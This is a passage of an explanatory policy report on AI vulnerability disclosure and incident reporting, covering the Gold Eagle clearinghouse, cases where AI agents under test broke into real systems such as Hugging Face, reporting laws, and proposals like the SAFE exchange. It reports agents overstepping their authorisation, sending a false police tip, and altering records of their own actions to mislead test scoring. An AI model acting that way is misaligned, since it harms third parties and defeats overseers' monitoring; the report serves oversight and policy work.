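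Reports pass through an existing system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs both VINCE and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), whose analysts have long connected people who find flaws with the companies that must fix them. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), Gold Eagle first checks reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the finder, the software's maker and CISA should publish at the same time, so that users learn about the flaw and the remedy together.

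Gold Eagle doesn't replace other ways of reporting a flaw. In the GateLink case, it would be most useful if the product's maker failed to answer, or if CISA had to help many water utilities install the fix at once.

### What the critics say

Cybersecurity Dive interviewed security experts a month after Gold Eagle's launch, and several thought the government had promised too much. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, said that preventing duplicate scanning "only works on the people inside the tent." Researchers outside the program will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it was more realistic for government agencies to coordinate their own scans.

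Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the security company Chainguard, thought the need for validation was already "a bit outdated," because organisations had learned to separate real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Stenberg's later experience with curl suggests that some maintainers still find this hard. Lorenc was more positive about telling people which flaws affect them and what to do. Moussouris thought a clearinghouse that checked reports, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well.

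Moussouris also warned that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. The Software Engineering Institute said VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached the analysts. This answers part of the objection, since software can remove many duplicates. But automation can't make a reluctant company issue a patch. In July Luta Security had compared such a clearinghouse to "an organism without a digestive system". If nobody helps the maintainers, sorting reports faster will only lengthen the queue at the next step.

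Alex Stamos, the chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the government did not need to step in, because private companies were doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat had started a project called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation had Akrites, and Chainguard had Athena. Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies in this market, but Lorenc hoped the industry projects would cooperate with Gold Eagle. The government can also contribute intelligence that the companies lack about which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting. That could make the ranking much better if officials can share it.

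The choice of the Treasury to lead the clearinghouse also drew criticism. Moussouris said the Treasury had no experience coordinating disclosure and lacked the trust that CERT/CC had built with researchers over decades. The government chose the Treasury partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA says it also helps run the clearinghouse, but Stamos would have preferred that the government restore CISA's staff and put CISA in charge.

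The danger of keeping so many unpatched flaws in one place is harder to address. A thief who broke into VINCE could get the details of flaws in many products at once. If VINCE held all 2,400 flaws from the queue example, good ranking would make the collection less valuable by removing the most dangerous ones early, but it would still be worth stealing. The operators could reduce the damage from a theft by storing working attack code separately and deleting it when a fix comes out. Reports that go straight to the maintainer don't need to enter the database.

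Companies considering Gold Eagle also face uncertainty about liability. A senior official said at the launch that the 2015 sharing act made the clearinghouse possible, according to The Record. But the law firm Wiley, in an alert that Mondaq republished, advised companies to ask whether the act protects everything they would do through Gold Eagle, and suggested that contracts or government policies might fill any gaps in protection.

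There appear to be no public results from Gold Eagle yet. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that, at the launch, the White House said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving flaws and deciding which were most urgent. Coverage into early September gave no figures for reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed, and none have surfaced since. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped." The most useful baseline would be the time from a report to an installed patch for the flaws that attackers are most likely to use. A count of reports received would be less useful because it would rise with every new AI model, even if Gold Eagle did not speed up repairs.

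## Who must be told when an AI test reaches real systems?

If an AI model breaks into someone's real systems during a test, the victim needs to know at once, not after the few weeks a tester can usually take to report a software flaw. The tester may also be the only one who can explain what happened. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into real systems during tests, and some victims did not hear about it for months.

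### OpenAI and Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped them. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by autonomous AI agents, but the company didn't know whose they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

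OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's report. On 17 July the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and on 21 July it said so publicly. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

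Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI notified Hugging Face about ten days after the attack began. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to work out what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's logs could have helped it identify which accounts the agents had used and what they had copied. A victim needs these facts to decide which passwords to replace and which customers to warn.

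After this one test, OpenAI had to notify others besides Hugging Face. In later updates to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly. It had also told a software maker about previously unknown flaws that the models had found.

### How long victims waited

The table lists the Hugging Face case and six others from 2026.

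| Case | Event | Tester found out | Victim told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents and an Australian Medicare statistics portal | June | August | 10 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
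| A test of Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmed in September |
| UK AISI's own test runs | July | Unknown | Unknown | Early August |
| An Anthropic model and US visa forms | May and August | Unknown | Unknown | October |
| An Anthropic model and the Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October |

Anthropic began reviewing its old test transcripts two days after OpenAI's public statement. It says it stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, identified three incidents the next day, a Friday, and notified the three organisations on Monday. It managed to reach two of them. PBS reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that two of the victims hadn't noticed anything.

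*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. One model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who criticised Anthropic for taking roughly two months to detect and report it.

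In most of the cases with known dates, the tester took much longer to notice the incident than to tell the victim. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident, then contacted the victims within three days. OpenAI took about a week to discover the Hugging Face attack and at most about a day to report it. Better monitoring would have helped far more in both cases than a legal deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident, which would have made little difference.

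The Australian case is the exception. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI confirmed its agents had accessed the portal used by Australia's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks later. A deadline could have shortened that delay if it had required notice to the victim.

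### What the law requires

Three laws require AI developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, whereas sharing findings with other companies remains voluntary.

| | California's frontier AI law | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for the largest general-purpose models, with enforcement from August 2026 |
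| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | Much the same as in California | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
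| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Must the developer tell the victim? | No | No | No |

California officials said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The threshold is high. According to HeadTopics' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and the known losses were a limited set of internal data and some passwords and keys.

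The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. This is closer to what happened, since two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had altered records of their own actions to mislead the test's automatic scoring. But the developer would have had to report the attack only if the deception materially increased that risk, which is hard to show when the agents were trying to cheat on a test.

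OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that alone doesn't show that the AI Act required it to, because companies sometimes report incidents as a precaution. The EU's voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

If all three laws had applied to the attack, and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the European code, and 4 August in California. OpenAI made a public statement on 21 July, before all three deadlines.

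None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. A developer could wait until the last permitted day to report to California's emergency office, and the victim might first learn of the incident from the news. In the Australian case, even a prompt report to that office wouldn't have gone to the agency that ran the portal. Data-breach laws don't fill this gap, because they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify others, and it can't do so if it hasn't noticed the break-in. Two of Anthropic's victims hadn't noticed theirs.

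The duties also fall on developers, not on everyone who runs tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that in UK AISI's runs, models from OpenAI and Anthropic engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" aimed at real people and organisations. Government institutes like UK AISI aren't developers, and neither are outside companies that run tests for developers. Their contracts with developers could require them to notify victims, but most of those contracts aren't public.

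### Proposals to tighten the rules

On 18 November a panel that advises California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended changing state law to cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand the range of incidents that companies must report (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The panel also proposed letting the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on reporting and shutdown powers.

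Widening the range of incidents that must be reported matters more than shortening the deadline. A 48-hour limit wouldn't have applied to the Hugging Face attack, because the law didn't cover it. GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. That would have helped Hugging Face, which spent its first days investigating an attacker it couldn't identify.

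A federal bill would go further and require companies to report some test results even if nothing had gone wrong. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangers, including capabilities that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure. In the invented GateLink case, the developer might have to report that its model got past a water utility's login page, even though it attacked only a copy. Commerce could pass the report to intelligence agencies and the police, but someone would still have to decide to warn the utilities, as with CAISI's test results.

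### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The technology industry has proposed a scheme of its own, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). On 4 August, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for public comment. Hugging Face helped write it, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

SAFE would cover the kind of incident that California's law missed. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three triggers:

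- an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission
- it breaches confidential information
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Members would report an incident regardless of whether anyone intended harm or the model believed its surroundings were simulated. They would also report some near misses and keep the evidence, including the agent's instructions and a record of its actions.

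Under SAFE's timetable, members would first notify affected organisations, as soon as possible, and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days "when appropriate", and an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government well before 10 September unless it learned of the access at the very end of August.

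Near misses are the most original part of the plan. An agent that tries to leave a test and fails harms nobody, so there is no victim to report it and no flawed product to patch. But other companies may be running similar agents in similar test environments. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that these cases would be the most valuable, because companies never publish them.

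The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) explains that SAFE could turn such reports into reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. If three developers reported that an agent had tried to contact a machine outside its mock network, SAFE could publish a test that places a harmless decoy just outside the network and records whether an agent tries to contact it. It could also publish a detection rule that stops a test as soon as any machine contacts an address that isn't on an approved list. Other developers could use both without learning which companies had the original problem.

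The draft takes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model. Pilots and others in aviation report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it uses the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

SAFE copies the confidentiality but can't offer the protection from penalties. Axios points out that it has no legal safe harbour for companies that report damaging details. The alliance hopes that the security industry's habit of sharing will be enough. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most to report, didn't belong to the alliance when it published the draft. Techzine reports that by September the alliance had moved to the Linux Foundation so that NVIDIA would no longer steer it. Competitors may find that arrangement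 easier to accept.

### Who should investigate?

OpenAI largely investigated itself after the Hugging Face attack. It also asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent analysis and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Their 91-page report is unusually detailed, but OpenAI limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who knew about the attack between 14 and 21 July and how the company decided whom to tell.

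Congress has two competing proposals for an outside investigator. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, has proposed an independent board instead, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

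| | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where the board sits | Inside CISA | Independent, with five members whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
| Powers | No power to regulate, enforce rules or assign liability | Not a regulator, but can issue subpoenas |
| What it investigates | Major incidents, after a majority vote and under published criteria | Major incidents, near misses and failures of oversight |
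| How it treats information | Rules to protect sensitive material | Public reports, and anonymous reporting of near misses |

The subpoena power is the most important difference in practice. A board without it depends on what a company chooses to hand over, and OpenAI's limit on METR and Redwood shows that this can leave out the most important days. Markey's bill also gives its board more independence. The Department of Homeland Security had a review board from 2022, and in 2024 that board publicly blamed Microsoft's avoidable mistakes for a break-in that exposed officials' email. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese attacks on telephone companies. The same could happen to a board inside CISA, although a law would make the board harder to abolish.

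The ROOT CAUSE Act has supporters in both parties, and companies could be more willing to talk because it does not assign liability. But neither board would help during an attack, because an investigation takes months and the victim needs the tester's information in the first few hours.

### Confidential or public?

A candid incident report describes what failed, who knew and when. Other developers can learn from it, but Hoefer points out that it is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. California's attorney general already sued OpenAI in November over attacks by its agents. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better than mandatory reports for near misses.

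The case for publicity is that companies haven't disclosed incidents reliably when the decision was left to them. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Publicity may also lead other companies to check their own records. OpenAI's public statement probably prompted Anthropic's review, given how soon the review followed. A confidential report to an exchange might not have had the same effect.

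Suppose a company finds an incident that outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering. Reporting it would cost the company $1 million in lawsuits and lost business, while being caught hiding it would cost $2 million. Silence would then cost $600,000 on average, so a company that cared only about money would not report the incident. A confidential channel that cut the cost of reporting to $500,000 would change that decision. So would a penalty that raised the cost of being caught to $5 million, because silence would then cost $1.5 million on average.

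A near miss has no victim to notice it, so the chance that outsiders find out may be only 1%. Even with the higher penalty, staying silent then costs the company $50,000 on average. It will report only if reporting costs less than that, so confidentiality matters much more for near misses than for actual break-ins.

Aviation has a roughly similar division. NASA collects reports of near misses in confidence, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and publishes what it finds. AI companies could likewise report near misses confidentially, but tell victims about real break-ins immediately and give the public a short factual account soon afterwards. A safe harbour could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let a victim sue over the break-in. A company that reported late could lose this protection.

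Voluntary reporting of near misses would leave out companies that don't take part. GovAI proposes making these reports mandatory and testing safe harbours that encourage candour. A more modest rule could require companies to keep near-miss records that an independent auditor can inspect.

### The missing national standard

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI developers must immediately disclose incidents that involve their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued that month define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. By this definition the visa applications look like an incident, although no one hacked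 anything. The practices also cover near misses and set up channels for reporting them to the three agencies.

At the task force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* cites a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official said the task force had urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they didn't report.

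The offer gives companies less protection than it seems to, because federal agencies can hold back their own enforcement but can't stop a state attorney general or a victim from suing. A company deciding whether to report would also have to trust that the policy will outlast the investigation. Legislation could give firmer protection, but the bills in Congress take different approaches. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026) would have NIST develop a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI, while Moran's bill would make reports to Commerce compulsory.

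As of early December, the government appears to have published no national reporting standard, and there is no public sign that agencies have adopted the liability limits. Michael's process could still close the main gap in the state and European laws if it required developers to contact the victim before or when they contact the government.
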